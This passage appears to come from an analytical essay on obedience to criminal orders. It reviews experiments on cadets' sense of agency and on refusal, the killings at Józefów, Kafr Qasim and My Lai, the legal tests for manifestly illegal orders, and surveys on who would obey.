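Orders weakened the sense of agency in civilians and senior cadets but made no clear difference to first-year cadets or privates. Orders from a uniformed captain had the same effect as orders from a civilian. Caspar and colleagues conclude that first-year cadets and privates have a reduced sense of agency even when they choose freely, as if they were always following orders. They suggest that officer training, which stresses accountability, may restore the sense of agency.

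The results support this interpretation less well than the table suggests. The researchers never directly compared the senior cadets with the civilians, and in the free trials the senior cadets did not differ significantly from the first-year cadets. Each score is also relative to the participant's own average, so it is hard to distinguish a man whose sense of agency is low throughout from one whose sense of agency is high throughout, since both would score near zero.

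The first-year cadets' results are also hard to attribute to training, because the first study tested them at the very start, when military life had had little time to change them. The researchers found no convincing sign that personality explained the result. They also found that cadets who later left had a stronger sense of agency than those who stayed, so the senior cadets' scores probably do not result from cadets with a weaker sense of agency dropping out. But the researchers compared different people at different stages, and only a study that followed the same cadets for five years could show what training does.

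The team also recorded the brain's response to the tone, as a measure of how fully people process the results of their actions. Senior cadets had a strong response and privates a weak one, with or without orders. Officer training may explain the difference, but the senior cadets also had far more education than the privates, which can affect this response.

Even if the interpretation is right, subordinates may not be the only ones affected. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, found that the sense of agency fell both in people who gave orders and in those who received them. Perhaps nobody in a chain of command feels fully responsible.

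Almost nobody in the 2020 study disobeyed, so it could not test whether a stronger sense of agency helps people refuse orders. A smaller brain-imaging study from 2025, with 19 officer cadets and 24 civilians, found that orders reduced the sense of agency similarly in both groups. Axel Cleeremans, one of the 2025 study's researchers, warns in AlphaGalileo's *Do we feel less moral responsibility when following orders?* that the result may not hold for soldiers who only carry out orders.

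### Cadets who could refuse

Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, studied refusal itself. They tested 53 Belgian officer cadets in their third or fourth year and compared them with 56 civilians. Participants lay in a brain scanner and watched live video of a stranger's hand. In each of two sessions, they heard 80 orders to shock the stranger and 40 orders not to. In pilot tests nobody had disobeyed, because people thought refusing would spoil the study. The experimenter therefore told participants they did not have to follow the instructions.

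With that permission, every cadet refused at least once. In one session, 62 percent of the cadets refused in at least a tenth of the trials, compared with 75 percent of the civilians. In the other, the figures were 66 and 71 percent. Overall, the cadets refused orders to shock somewhat less often than the civilians, but the difference was barely statistically significant. Six cadets refused nearly all such orders. Five civilians but no cadets often gave shocks when the experimenter had told them not to.

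Cadets may obey more because they are used to orders, but the comparison with civilians is flawed because the two groups were paid differently. Civilians kept the five cents they earned for each shock. Cadets are not allowed to earn extra income during working hours, so their money went to an association or charity of their choice, which gave them a better excuse for obeying. The cadets also wore civilian clothes and took orders from a researcher in a hospital, so the study shows how they respond to a scientist, not to their own officers.

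The rise from almost no refusals to many is more striking than the gap between the groups. It suggests that some people obey harmful orders because they don't realize they can refuse. Armies could teach soldiers this in training, and most say they do. But in this experiment the person giving the orders told participants they could refuse, which an officer who wants prisoners shot won't do.

Cadets who had a stronger sense of agency or felt worse about giving shocks refused more often. Yet the cadets' sense of agency seemed weaker in the trials where they refused than in those where they obeyed, and some of the statistical tests of this were inconclusive. These results are weak evidence that training soldiers to feel more in control of their actions would make them refuse criminal orders, though the idea is reasonable. An experiment on people who had lived through a genocide points more toward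 empathy. AlphaGalileo's *The brains of genocide perpetrators and rescuers analysed* describes how Caspar's team ordered former perpetrators, bystanders and rescuers to take money from another person. Rescuers responded more strongly to the other person's sadness, and people with stronger responses refused more often.

### From the laboratory to war

Several differences between the laboratory and war should make soldiers more obedient than Milgram's participants. A soldier who refuses risks prison. He must still live with his superior and his comrades the next day, and what he does may endanger them. His victim may be someone he sees as an enemy, whereas Milgram's learner was a likable fellow volunteer. A soldier has also practiced obeying for months or years.

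Other differences should make soldiers refuse more often. Milgram's participants knew of no rule for when to stop, while soldiers have learned that they must not kill prisoners. The experimenter also assured participants that the shocks would do no lasting harm, which an officer cannot say about an execution. Soldiers also risk prison if they obey a criminal order. In the field, they can often avoid the act without a confrontation, and the telephone version of Milgram's experiment suggests that people do this when they can.

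Comrades could make a soldier more or less likely to obey, depending on what they do. The time available to decide also matters. Milgram thought his participants had little time to reflect, since the learner's protests began within minutes. A soldier may have anywhere from a few seconds to a whole night.

The combined effect of these influences is unknown, so 65 percent is not an estimate of how many soldiers would obey a criminal order. Some of the effects probably work in the same direction for soldiers, making it easier to refuse when the victim is close, the superior is away, or others have already refused. The experiments also cast doubt on the idea that people usually refuse orders they recognize as wrong, because many of Milgram's participants said it was wrong to continue but did so even though nobody could punish them for stopping.

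The evidence is weakest for privates, the soldiers who most often have to carry out unlawful orders. Tricoche and colleagues tested future officers, and the privates in Caspar's 2020 study almost never refused an order, so there is still no useful measure of what makes a private refuse.

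## Józefów 1942 and Kafr Qasim 1956: the same order, different responses

At Józefów in Poland, a German commander told his men to shoot Jewish civilians but let some of them decline. At Kafr Qasim in Israel, border police received an order to shoot anyone who broke a curfew, and most of the officers who heard it held their fire. In each massacre the men received the same order, so the order alone can't explain why some shot and others didn't.

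### Trapp's offer

The nearly 500 men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 had an average age of 39, and most were dockers, drivers and clerks from Hamburg. About a quarter of the rank and file belonged to the Nazi Party. In *One Day in Jozefow*, Browning (1991) reconstructed what they did from German investigators' interrogations of 210 former members in the 1960s and early 1970s.

In July 1942 the battalion received orders to send the young men among Józefów's 1,800 Jews to a labor camp and shoot the rest, about 1,500 women, children and old people. The law of armed conflict already forbade killing civilians in occupied territory. German military law also made a subordinate punishable for obeying an order he knew was meant to bring about a crime.

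Major Wilhelm Trapp told his men about the task at dawn on 13 July, with tears in his eyes. He said he didn't like the orders but that they came from above, and he reminded the men that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany. Then he offered to excuse any older men who did not feel up to it. One man stepped forward. When the man's captain began to berate him, Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve others then stepped forward too. The men who stepped forward made up less than 3 percent of the battalion, although some of the younger men may have thought the offer did not apply to them.

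More men avoided shooting as the day went on. The captain of the 1st company refused several who asked for other work, but the company's first sergeant gave guard duty to those who asked him instead. Around midday he also released the older shooters. In the 2nd company, a sergeant repeated Trapp's offer, but nobody accepted. In another unit, a policeman told his lieutenant that he was "very weak" and the lieutenant excused him. Some men stayed near the trucks and pretended to be busy, and others missed on purpose. One man stopped shooting after finding that his second victim was a German mother from Kassel.

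In his 1992 book, excerpted as *Ordinary Men* (Browning, 2024), Browning estimates that perhaps 10 percent of the men, and certainly no more than 20 percent, did not become killers. That is several times the number who stepped forward at dawn, when the men had only just learned what the task was. In a passage quoted in LitCharts' *Ordinary Men*, a study guide, Browning writes that only a dozen "instinctively seized the moment" to get out. A count of refusals at that point would have missed most of the men who eventually avoided killing, but some of the men who got out later had already shot someone.

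The men who stayed out of the shooting suffered little for it. The man who first stepped forward went on almost every operation against partisans but not on the "Jew hunts", the searches for Jews hiding in the forests. Another man who had not shot at Józefów got extra guard duty and no promotion. Browning adds that in hundreds of postwar trials, no defendant or lawyer could document a case in which someone who refused to kill unarmed civilians suffered the dire punishment that was supposedly inevitable.

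### What the men who did not shoot said

A reserve lieutenant who owned a lumber business had refused the day before, when Trapp briefed his officers. He said he could not take part in shooting unarmed women and children, and Trapp's adjutant assigned him to escort the laborers instead. He later asked for a transfer because he disagreed with the battalion's "non-police" work, and he returned to Hamburg and was promoted. His complaint about non-police work comes closer to a legal objection than any other reason Browning reports in the essay, but even he did not call the order illegal.

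When investigators questioned him two decades later, the lieutenant said he had not needed a police career because he had a business to go home to, and that he already knew many Jews. A craftsman who had refused also said he had not needed a police career. Browning suspects that the lieutenant stressed the career reason to avoid condemning former colleagues who were then on trial. The lieutenant was also inconsistent. Shortly before he went home, when Trapp was absent and the local Security Police were giving the orders, he led his men to a shooting.

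Most of the others who did not shoot said they were too weak. Browning points out that claiming to be too weak, unlike claiming to be too good, did not reproach a man's comrades. Some of those who pleaded weak nerves may therefore have judged the killings to be a crime and kept quiet about it. Others were probably just sickened. Both groups would have given the same excuse, so it is poor evidence of whether a man recognized that the order was unlawful.

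### Conformity or antisemitism

Browning first rules out several other explanations. Trapp's offer and his protection of the first man to accept it make duress implausible. Nobody had selected these men as killers, since the battalion was made up of whoever was still available. Hardly any of them had been in combat, so they were not taking revenge for dead friends. The surviving training materials did not prepare policemen to shoot women and children, and the most detailed racial pamphlet came out in 1943, after the battalion had killed or deported nearly all the Jews in its area.

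Browning puts the most weight on conformity. The battalion had to shoot even if one man didn't, so anyone who stepped out left a horrible job to his comrades, the only people he could turn to in a hostile country. Some men admitted that they had not wanted to look like cowards. Because people more readily admit to obeying than to conforming, Browning infers that conformity mattered even more than the men conceded. The inference is reasonable but not secure, because a defendant in the 1960s could admit to cowardice with less shame than to hatred.

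Four years after Browning's book, the political scientist Daniel Goldhagen drew a very different conclusion from the same interrogations in *Hitler's Willing Executioners*. He argued that German culture had long held an especially extreme antisemitism, which had convinced these men that killing Jews was right. In his view, they needed little pressure to shoot, and few accepted the offer to be excused because few objected. He read their distress as revulsion at blood and shattered skulls, not as moral doubt.

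Browning's explanation implies that many policemen felt the killing was wrong and did it anyway, while Goldhagen's implies that most saw nothing wrong with it and that Trapp was offering to excuse them from something they approved of. Neither explanation shows whether the men thought the order was legal, since a convinced antisemite could still know that the law forbade shooting children, and a horrified man could assume that whatever the state ordered was lawful.

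Browning thinks antisemitism played a part. He thinks years of propaganda, together with the war, had left the men feeling no obligation to Jews, which made it easier to go along with the others. The disagreement is over whether hatred was enough to make them kill without pressure from the group.

The interrogations are good evidence of what happened, because several men described the same events. The testimony about Trapp's offer is especially credible, since it undermined the defense that nobody had a choice. The interrogations are much weaker evidence of motive. The men spoke more than 20 years later, some as suspects, and German law treated racial hatred as a base motive that could make a killing murder. The interrogators barely asked about antisemitism, and the men didn't bring it up. Investigators in Hamburg also couldn't question Trapp, whom a Polish court had sentenced to death. *The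 Gustav Wilhelm Trapp Trial on July 6, 1948* (Szurek, 2013) discusses the documents from that case.

Goldhagen disregarded statements that excused the speaker unless other evidence supported them. This removes convenient lies, but it also removes most of the evidence of reluctance, which favors his conclusion. Browning's account better explains some important evidence: many policemen avoided shooting infants despite their orders, and some spared people when nobody was watching. Disgust at blood could also explain part of this. But one man's testimony fits Goldhagen's account better. He said that he had not thought about it at the time, and only years later began to consider that he had done wrong.

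### The briefing at Kafr Qasim

Kafr Qasim was an Arab village near Israel's border with Jordan. Its people were Israeli citizens but lived under military rule, with a nightly curfew. On 29 October 1956, the first day of the Suez war, the brigade commander, Colonel Issachar Shadmi, moved the start of the curfew to 5 p.m. The village got half an hour's notice, according to the Akevot Institute, an Israeli research group that publishes the trial documents. People working outside the village did not know about the change.

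Shadmi gave the order to Major Shmuel Malinki, who commanded a Border Police battalion. Bilsky's *Kufr Qassem* quotes Malinki's testimony that he asked what to do about a civilian who came home without knowing of the curfew. According to Malinki, Shadmi said he wanted no sentiment and no arrests, and added "Allah Yerahmo" ("God have mercy on him"), an Arabic phrase used of the dead. Shadmi denied that they had discussed returning workers. A government commission believed Shadmi but didn't explain why. Malinki had an obvious motive to blame his superior, though it was no stronger than Shadmi's motive to deny the account.

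The instructions Malinki then gave his own men are less in doubt. CounterPunch (2008) reports that when someone at his briefing asked about women and children who came back late, he answered, "Without sentiment, the curfew applies to everyone." According to Informed Comment (2022), Malinki told the court that when asked about people unaware of the new curfew, he had answered with the same Arabic phrase, meaning that his men should kill them.

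*Transcripts of Kafr Qasem massacre trial revealed* (Aderet, 2022) describes testimony that Israel kept secret for more than 60 years. Chaim Levy, the company commander responsible for Kafr Qasim, said he had heard that the order applied to workers returning from the fields, and that a commander had called some deaths "desirable". Aderet attributes this remark to Shadmi, but *IDF releases court documents from Kafr Kassem massacre* (Joffre, 2022) attributes it to the battalion commander, Malinki.

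Whoever said it, the officers could not claim that they had overlooked the workers. Someone had asked about them, and everyone present learned from the answer that some of the people they would be shooting had done nothing wrong.

### Who fired and who did not

Lieutenant Gabriel Dahan's platoon stopped and shot villagers as they came home on foot, on bicycles and in trucks. In one group, a man named Isma'il asked Dahan why he wanted to shoot them. Dahan told him to shut up, gave the order and fired.

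The Akevot Institute counts 47 people killed in Kafr Qasim within about an hour, and a boy and a man killed in the nearby villages of Taybeh and Tira. Residents count 51 because they include the unborn child of a woman who was eight months pregnant and an old man who lost his grandson in the killings and whose heart stopped a few hours later. Aderet gives 50, and Segev (2022) gives 53 in *Israeli Soldiers in 1956 Kafr Qasem Massacre*.

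Accounts of the other villages differ. +972 Magazine's *‘Bad apple’ narrative still rotten 57 years after Kafr Qasim Massacre* reports that Dahan was the only one of eight officers who carried out the order. The Conversation's *Remembering the Palestinians murdered at Kafr Qasim six decades ago* reports that two of three units ignored it. The first figure may refer to platoons and the second to companies. One officer, Yehuda Frankental, rejected the order on his own initiative. Levy did not openly refuse it but left his platoon commanders to use their own moral judgment. People also died in two of the other villages, Taybeh and Tira.

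Holding fire doesn't prove that an officer judged the order unlawful. He may have found it cruel, or assumed that nobody meant him to shoot laborers on their way home. Levy's testimony shows how confused an officer's judgment could be. He agreed that only someone who knows about a curfew can violate it, but said of the order to kill people who didn't know: "Today I find this unreasonable. At the time, I thought it was reasonable." Yet he had left the decision to his subordinates, which suggests that he already had doubts. He also had a reason to play them down, because if he admitted recognizing the order as criminal, he would have to explain why he didn't stop it.

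The figure of seven officers in eight is also weak evidence of how ordinary policemen respond to criminal orders. If a platoon commander told his men to let workers through, they obeyed him by doing so, and only he had received a criminal order and set it aside.

Some soldiers testified that the killings were meant to frighten the villagers into submitting or fleeing across the border. Levy connected the order with a secret plan, code-named Mole, to remove Arabs from the area if the war spread. The general in charge of the region said the curfew was supposed to protect the villagers. The Akevot Institute reported that in 2022 a military court released hundreds of pages of transcript but kept the plan closed. Presenting the massacre as policy could help the defendants. But if they believed it was policy, they understood that killing innocent people was part of the purpose, and some still thought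 it justified.

### The black flag and the sentences

Eleven border policemen stood trial for the killings. Several claimed that the villagers had run away before the shooting, but Judge Benjamin Halevy rejected this as a lie. The claim suggests that they later knew how bad the truth would sound, but it doesn't show that they knew this before they fired.

Halevy ruled that a soldier must disobey an order that is manifestly illegal. He introduced the image of a black flag flying over such an order as a warning that reads "forbidden". He excluded illegality that only legal scholars could find. In his words, manifest illegality "pierces the eye and revolts the heart", provided that the eye is not blind and the heart is not "impenetrable or corrupt".

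The curfew had a second legal defect, of a kind the test leaves out. Under the emergency regulations, only the military governor could impose a curfew, and Shadmi had changed the hours by word of mouth without the governor's authority. The officers who let the workers through were therefore still enforcing an unlawful curfew, but a lieutenant could hardly have known that.

The court convicted eight men and acquitted three in October 1958. It sentenced Malinki to 17 years in prison and Dahan to 15. An appeal court cut these sentences to 14 and 10 years, gave squad commander Shalom Ofer 10 years and gave the others three years each. Further reductions and pardons freed the last of the men by November 1959, or in early 1960 according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sealed Court Transcripts of Kafr Qasim Massacre Trial Revealed after 66 Years*. Another court acquitted Shadmi of the killings and fined him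 ten prutot, about one cent, for changing the curfew without authority.

If seven of eight officers really did hold their fire, their conduct somewhat supports Halevy's belief that the illegality was plain. The court cited the other officers when it rejected Dahan's claim that he had no choice. This was a sound answer to duress, because their conduct proved that an officer in his position could refuse, but it does not prove that Dahan recognized the order as illegal.

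No number of failures could refute Halevy's test, however, because under its last condition any officer who sees nothing wrong has a blind eye or a corrupt heart, and the fault is his. The test therefore sets out what the law requires soldiers to see. Whether most people do see it is a separate question, and the answer affects how fair the requirement is. A state may reasonably demand that officers recognize the murder of farm workers even if some of them don't, just as it demands that drivers notice red lights.

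Almost all the policemen at Józefów were horrified, at least at first, so their hearts had revolted in the sense Halevy described, but most of them shot anyway. A man can be revolted enough to ask his sergeant to excuse him without concluding that the order is void.

### What a permitted exit changed

Differences in circumstances could explain why so few men left at Józefów, where the commander allowed it, while most officers at Kafr Qasim held fire without permission. Trapp's men had moments to decide and had to step forward in front of the whole battalion. The Israeli officers had a few hours, were each posted to a village away from Malinki, and could quietly let people go home. People in Milgram's experiments also disobeyed more when the experimenter left the room and gave orders by telephone. The victims at Kafr Qasim were also fellow citizens, while the policemen at Józefów had lived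 under Nazi propaganda for nearly a decade. Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most.

Permission to refuse had a much larger effect on the Belgian cadets than on the men at Józefów. Every cadet refused at least once to give a shock when the experimenter allowed it. But a cadet in the scanner could refuse without leaving unpleasant work to his friends, while the men at Józefów still faced the shame of abandoning their comrades even after permission removed the fear of punishment.

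Trapp's offer to excuse men from the shooting also did not protect the victims. The men who accepted it were not disobeying him, and others took their places in the firing squads until about 1,500 people were dead. At Kafr Qasim, an officer who refused to carry out the order could protect everyone returning to the village assigned to him, because his decision applied to his whole platoon. How many people recognize a criminal order may therefore matter less than whether one of them has the authority to stop it.

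## My Lai, 1968: who fired, who refused and who reported

An officer at Kafr Qasim could spare a whole village by ignoring his order, but when several American soldiers refused to shoot villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam on 16 March 1968, others kept firing. A helicopter pilot from another unit then landed between the troops and some of the survivors, and reported the killings the same day. An Army inquiry under Lieutenant General William Peers later estimated that at least 175 and possibly more than 400 people died in My Lai and a neighboring hamlet.

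### What Captain Medina ordered

The troops at My Lai belonged to Charlie Company, which had been in Vietnam for about three months. Peers's staff found that its men were close to the Army average. The company had taken repeated casualties from mines, booby traps and snipers but had never met the enemy in open battle, conditions similar to those in Lifton's account of an atrocity-producing situation. On 15 March, after a memorial service for the company's dead, Captain Ernest Medina briefed his men on the next day's attack. According to intelligence reports, the civilians would be gone and the company would face a veteran battalion of the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas.

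The lead opinion in Lieutenant William Calley's appeal, *United States v William L. Calley, Jr* (Quinn, 1973), sets out two versions of Medina's briefing. Medina testified that he told the men to burn the huts, kill the livestock, close the wells and destroy the crops. He said that when someone asked about killing women and children, he answered no and told the men to use common sense and shoot back only at people who were armed and attacking. Calley, one of Medina's platoon leaders, testified that Medina ordered them to kill every living thing and leave no Vietnamese behind them. Other witnesses gave some support to each version.

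The Peers inquiry came closer to Calley's version. According to Common Dreams (2008), it found that the troops had been led to believe that everyone in the village should be killed, and heard testimony that two company commanders had told their platoon leaders this. A court-martial nevertheless acquitted Medina of all charges in 1971. Calley and Medina both had an obvious motive to lie, and so did many of the witnesses, who were on trial themselves or feared they would be.

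Medina may never have explicitly told his men to kill everyone. *The My Lai Massacre*, the opening chapter of *Crimes of Obedience* (1989) by the social psychologists Herbert Kelman and V. Lee Hamilton, describes orders that were vague from the start. The task force commander, Lieutenant Colonel Frank Barker, apparently issued nothing in writing. He said in his briefings that all the innocent people would be at the market by 7 a.m., and he gave no instructions for any who were not. Peers found that each level of command then embellished the order and the intelligence, until the soldiers expected an armed camp with hardly any civilians. A soldier who believed this could have understood "destroy the enemy" as an order to kill everyone.

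If Calley's version is right, Medina gave a manifestly unlawful order, because it covered children, and the men had a night to think about it. If Medina's version is right, nobody had yet ordered the soldiers to kill civilians, and they had to notice for themselves that the village did not match the briefing. They met no hostile fire, and by about 8 a.m. nobody they encountered was armed.

### The men with Calley, and the helicopter crew

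Private First Class Paul Meadlo was guarding 30 to 40 old men, women and children when Calley told him, "You know what to do," and left. Meadlo kept guarding them until Calley came back ten or fifteen minutes later and asked why they were not dead. Meadlo said he had not realized that Calley wanted them killed. Calley said that he did, and both men opened fire, with Meadlo crying as he shot.

At an irrigation ditch nearby, Calley and Meadlo shot a second group, which Meadlo put at 75 to 100 people. Calley ordered Private First Class James Dursi to shoot too, but Dursi stood still. Meadlo, in tears, yelled at him to fire, and Dursi answered that he couldn't and wouldn't. Specialist Robert Maples refused to give Calley his machine gun. Specialist Ronald Grzesik testified that Calley told him to "finish them off" and that he refused. He claimed under oath not to know whom Calley meant, although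 he had earlier indicated that he had a good idea. Private First Class Herbert Carter shot himself in the foot, possibly to get away.

Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson was flying over the area with his crew, Glenn Andreotta and Lawrence Colburn. He dropped smoke markers beside wounded civilians so that the soldiers would treat them, but the soldiers killed them. Thompson radioed a protest to headquarters. He then landed, stood between American troops and villagers hiding in a bunker, and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they shot at the villagers. Other helicopters evacuated the villagers at his request. The crew later went back to the ditch and rescued a child from under the bodies.

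| Person | Recognition | Refusal | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calley | Denied it | None | None |
| Meadlo | Distressed, but his view of the law is unknown | None at first; later argued with Calley | Spoke on television in November 1969 |
| Dursi | Unknown | Refused openly | Testified at Calley's trial |
| Maples | Unknown | Refused to give up his gun | Testified at Calley's trial |
| Grzesik | Probable, though he hedged under oath | Refused openly | Testified at Calley's trial |
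| Carter | Unknown | Possibly, by injuring himself | Did not testify at Calley's trial |
| Thompson | Yes | Had no order to kill, but intervened | Complained the same day |
| Ronald Haeberle and Jay Roberts, Army photographer and reporter | Unknown | Had no order to kill | None at the time; newspapers published Haeberle's photographs in November 1969 |

The evidence in the recognition column is the weakest. Dursi may have said "I can't" because he thought the order was illegal, because he thought it was immoral, or out of plain horror. The best evidence of recognition is Thompson's complaint to his superiors about serious war crimes, but he had not been ordered to kill anyone.

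Calley testified that his training had taught him to assume all orders were legal, and to carry out a doubtful one first and complain afterwards. But he also admitted knowing that prisoners had to be treated with respect, and that his unit normally questioned villagers and released those who could account for themselves. He therefore knew at least part of the rule, which complicates his denial. Kelman and Hamilton mostly describe people who suspend their own morals to obey. Tyler (1990), reviewing their book in *The Social Psychology of Authority*, thinks some of the officers look more ambitious than troubled, like employees who work out what the organization wants and do more of it than anyone asked. Such an officer may never consider whether an order is lawful, because he isn't looking for a reason to refuse it.

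### How the reports were suppressed

Thompson's radio message reached Barker, who called Medina. Medina later claimed that he told Calley it was "enough for today". Thompson then complained through his own chain of command. According to the Peers findings, reproduced by the trial archive Famous Trials, inadequate responses at each level delayed action on the complaint and weakened it before it reached Major General Samuel Koster, the division commander. Koster told the brigade commander, Colonel Oran Henderson, to investigate. The findings describe Henderson's investigation as "little more than a pretense" and state that Koster accepted his reports without an effective review. The division staff handled the matter as the accidental killing of 20 to 28 civilians.

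According to Peers's findings, also on Famous Trials, Medina told his men not to talk about the day, advised at least one of them not to write to his congressman, and gave false reports of how many civilians had died and how. He also objected when superiors ordered the company back to the hamlet.

The reporting rules made the massacre easier to conceal. Soldiers had to report war crimes to their commanding officer, but the rules were unclear about what to do if the commander had taken part in the crime or approved it. A private in Charlie Company who followed them would have reported the massacre to his commander, Medina. Peers found that some officers and enlisted men had met this minimum duty to report, and that the facts would probably have come out quickly if they had done more.

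Ronald Ridenhour, a soldier who had not been at My Lai, heard about it from a friend in late April 1968. He was skeptical, but other men told him similar stories over the following months. On 29 March 1969, he sent a letter to 30 people, including the president, Pentagon officials and members of Congress. *The My Lai Massacre and Its Cover-up* (Goldstein, Marshall and Schwartz, 1976) dates the events that followed. The Army's Inspector General received the case in April, Thompson picked Calley out of a line-up in June, and the Army charged Calley in September. The reporter Seymour Hersh published the first newspaper story on 13 November, and the Army ordered the Peers inquiry later that month. Unlike the men of Charlie Company, Ridenhour had no part in the crime to hide, and by the time he wrote he was a civilian, with no commander who could punish him.

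The Peers report listed 30 people suspected of offenses in the massacre or the cover-up. When the Army released it in November 1974, courts-martial had convicted only one of them, Calley, and acquitted three. Prosecutors had dropped the charges against 12 others before trial. Goldstein and colleagues don't think weak evidence alone can explain this record. A soldier who followed the news could conclude that keeping quiet about a massacre carried little risk.

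The Army awarded Thompson the Distinguished Flying Cross, but the citation praised him for rescuing children caught between the Viet Cong and advancing American forces. It omitted the unusual part of his conduct, that he had protected them from the Americans. Goldstein and colleagues argue that armies should reward justified disobedience as they reward other courage. They also ask what should happen to a soldier who disobeys in good faith but is wrong about the law. Time's *The Clamor Over Calley* reported that soldiers who refused an order rarely proved at their court-martial that it was illegal.

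### What Peers found about training

Peers concluded that many soldiers in the brigade had received inadequate training in what to do about orders they thought were plainly illegal, how to report war crimes, and how the Geneva Conventions protect prisoners and noncombatants. Calley's account of his own training is consistent with the finding about illegal orders. Peers primarily blamed the orders for the massacre, not poor training. He also found that parts of the brigade had developed a permissive attitude toward the mistreatment of civilians.

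Poor training also explains only part of what happened, because some men in the company fired and others refused, though they had presumably received much the same instruction. More lessons on the Geneva Conventions might have helped with less obvious orders, but few soldiers can have needed them to know that they should not shoot babies. Instruction on disobedience and reporting might have helped more, because it could at least have taught privates that they could take their doubts to someone above their captain.

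Peers also found that official policy at every level clearly called for the protection of noncombatants. But Common Dreams reports that one directive by General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, excluded civilians in areas long under communist control, such as My Lai, from his policy of humane treatment. It concludes that Peers should have held Westmoreland responsible for the orders. That conclusion goes too far, since excluding people from a policy of humane treatment is not an order to kill them. But if the troops learned of such a distinction, it could have encouraged them to regard these villagers as enemies.

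### Ordinary understanding, or the commonest

Calley's main defense at his court-martial was that he had obeyed Medina. The military judge, Colonel Reid Kennedy, instructed the jury that any order to kill unresisting people in American custody would be illegal. If the jurors accepted that Calley might have been acting on such an order, they had to decide whether he knew it was unlawful, and could consider his rank, education, training and experience. If they were not sure that he knew, they had to decide whether "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known in those circumstances, regardless of Calley's own abilities.

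The court-martial members convicted Calley in March 1971 of murdering 22 people and assaulting a child with intent to kill. They did not have to say why they rejected his defense that Medina had ordered the killings. They may have believed that Medina gave no such order, that Calley knew the order was illegal, or that he should have known. The verdict therefore doesn't establish whether he recognized the order as unlawful.

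On appeal, Calley's lawyers said the judge should have asked whether the illegality would be obvious to a person of "the commonest understanding". Under the existing standard, they argued, a slow-witted soldier risked death for disobeying in wartime and an equally serious punishment for obeying. The three appeal judges disagreed about this:

- *Quinn* thought the wording made no difference, because even the most ignorant man in the Army must be presumed to know that he may not kill infants and unarmed civilians who cannot resist.
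- *Duncan* rejected that presumption, since the members had to decide what Calley knew. He upheld the conviction because he thought no reasonable test would have changed the result. He admitted that any objective standard could be unjust to the soldier with "the slowest wit and quickest obedience".
- *Darden* dissented and wanted a rehearing. In *United States v. Calley* he argued that the defense should protect even those "at the lowest end of the scale of intelligence and experience".

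Darden would have allowed a conviction only if almost every member of the armed forces would have immediately recognized that the order was illegal, and if the accused should have recognized this given his own age, rank, intelligence, experience and training. Quinn pointed out that the second condition might demand more of Calley than the existing rule did, because Calley was an officer.

The first condition is a factual claim about soldiers, which researchers could test by giving a representative sample of troops the facts of a case. For My Lai, Darden had some reason for doubt. Calley said his unit had taken sniper fire from the rear when it left villagers behind, and that he had been told the villagers were all enemies. But Meadlo was guarding the people at the trail, and even a soldier of low intelligence could see that a baby in its mother's arms was not a sniper. Dursi and Maples were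 both junior to Calley, and their refusals weaken his plea that he could not have been expected to know better. The refusals don't prove that almost everyone would have recognized the crime, because others at the same ditch fired.

### What Americans said they would do

In 1971, after William Calley's conviction, Kelman and Hamilton surveyed a national sample of 990 American adults. They asked people to imagine being soldiers in Vietnam whose superiors ordered them to shoot everyone, including old men, women and children, in a village suspected of helping the enemy.

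| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I would follow orders and shoot | 51% |
| I would refuse | 33% |
| Most people would follow orders and shoot | 67% |

Milgram's students had predicted that almost nobody would give the strongest shock, but half the respondents in this survey said they would shoot children on command. While 51 percent said they would shoot, 67 percent said most people would, which suggests that some respondents thought better of themselves than of others or did not want to admit what they would do. Their answer about most people may be a better guide to how they would act themselves.

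The survey had no question about whether the order was lawful. Some of the 51 percent may have thought that suspicion of helping the enemy justified the killing, while others may have recognized that it was a crime and expected to commit it anyway. Public sympathy for Calley probably raised the figure too, since someone who thought the Army had made him a scapegoat could say "I would have done the same" to show support. In a Gallup poll of 522 adults that April, reproduced by Famous Trials, 79 percent called Calley's life sentence too harsh. In another poll, 77 percent agreed that the soldiers at My Lai were only following orders.

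Kelman and Hamilton were mainly interested in whom people held responsible. Some respondents held subordinates responsible for crimes committed under orders, while others said Calley had only done what his role required. The second view could weaken soldiers' recognition of unlawful orders in the way the Red Cross studies described.

Such leniency persisted after Vietnam. Stanford News' *In a war perceived as just, many Americans excuse soldiers* reports a survey by political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino in which half the respondents would let a massacre of women and children go unpunished if the soldiers were fighting for a just cause. These respondents too may have known the massacre was illegal, since people can oppose punishing something they recognize as a crime.

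### What distinguishes refusers

Whitehead's doctoral thesis on why soldiers disobey illegal orders, *Breaking the Chain of Command* (2021), compares My Lai with the East German rules on firing at citizens who tried to flee to the West. Whitehead argues that institutions make violence routine and dehumanize its victims, and that the people around a soldier sustain this. If she is right, a soldier outside the group should find it easier to refuse.

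Being outside the company probably made it easier to object to the killing or report it, as Thompson and Ridenhour did. Thompson belonged to an aviation unit, did not answer to Calley or Medina, and had not sat through Medina's briefing after the memorial service. But being an outsider was not enough by itself. Barker, Henderson and Koster were also in helicopters overhead that morning, and none of them landed to stop the killing, although they may have seen less than Thompson did. Haeberle and Roberts came from brigade headquarters and reported nothing. Nor was it necessary to be an outsider, since Dursi and Maples were members of the platoon and refused.

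Higher rank does not seem to make refusal more likely. At My Lai the known refusers on the ground were junior enlisted men, while at Kafr Qasim they were officers. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's teaching guide *Ordinary Soldiers* describes a better test, in which officers in similar posts received the same order. In 1941 a German battalion commander in Belarus ordered his company commanders to kill the Jews in their areas. One complied at once, another complied after asking for the order in writing, and a third refused. Rank has more effect on what a refusal achieves, as Kafr Qasim showed.

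Earlier moral commitments are the most appealing explanation for refusal and the hardest to test, because investigators usually learn about them from the refuser himself, after the event. Kelman and Hamilton argue that people mostly challenge an authority when they can appeal to another of at least equal standing. Religion, the law or a personal conviction could be that other authority. Their argument is plausible, but the refusals at My Lai do little to support it, since Dursi did not mention God, the Geneva Conventions or anything else he might have relied on when he spoke to Meadlo. Kitterman (1988), who studied Germans who refused to kill civilians and prisoners in the Second World War, examined their legal knowledge separately from their personal reasons. More studies should do this, because a man can refuse for religious reasons without knowing any law.

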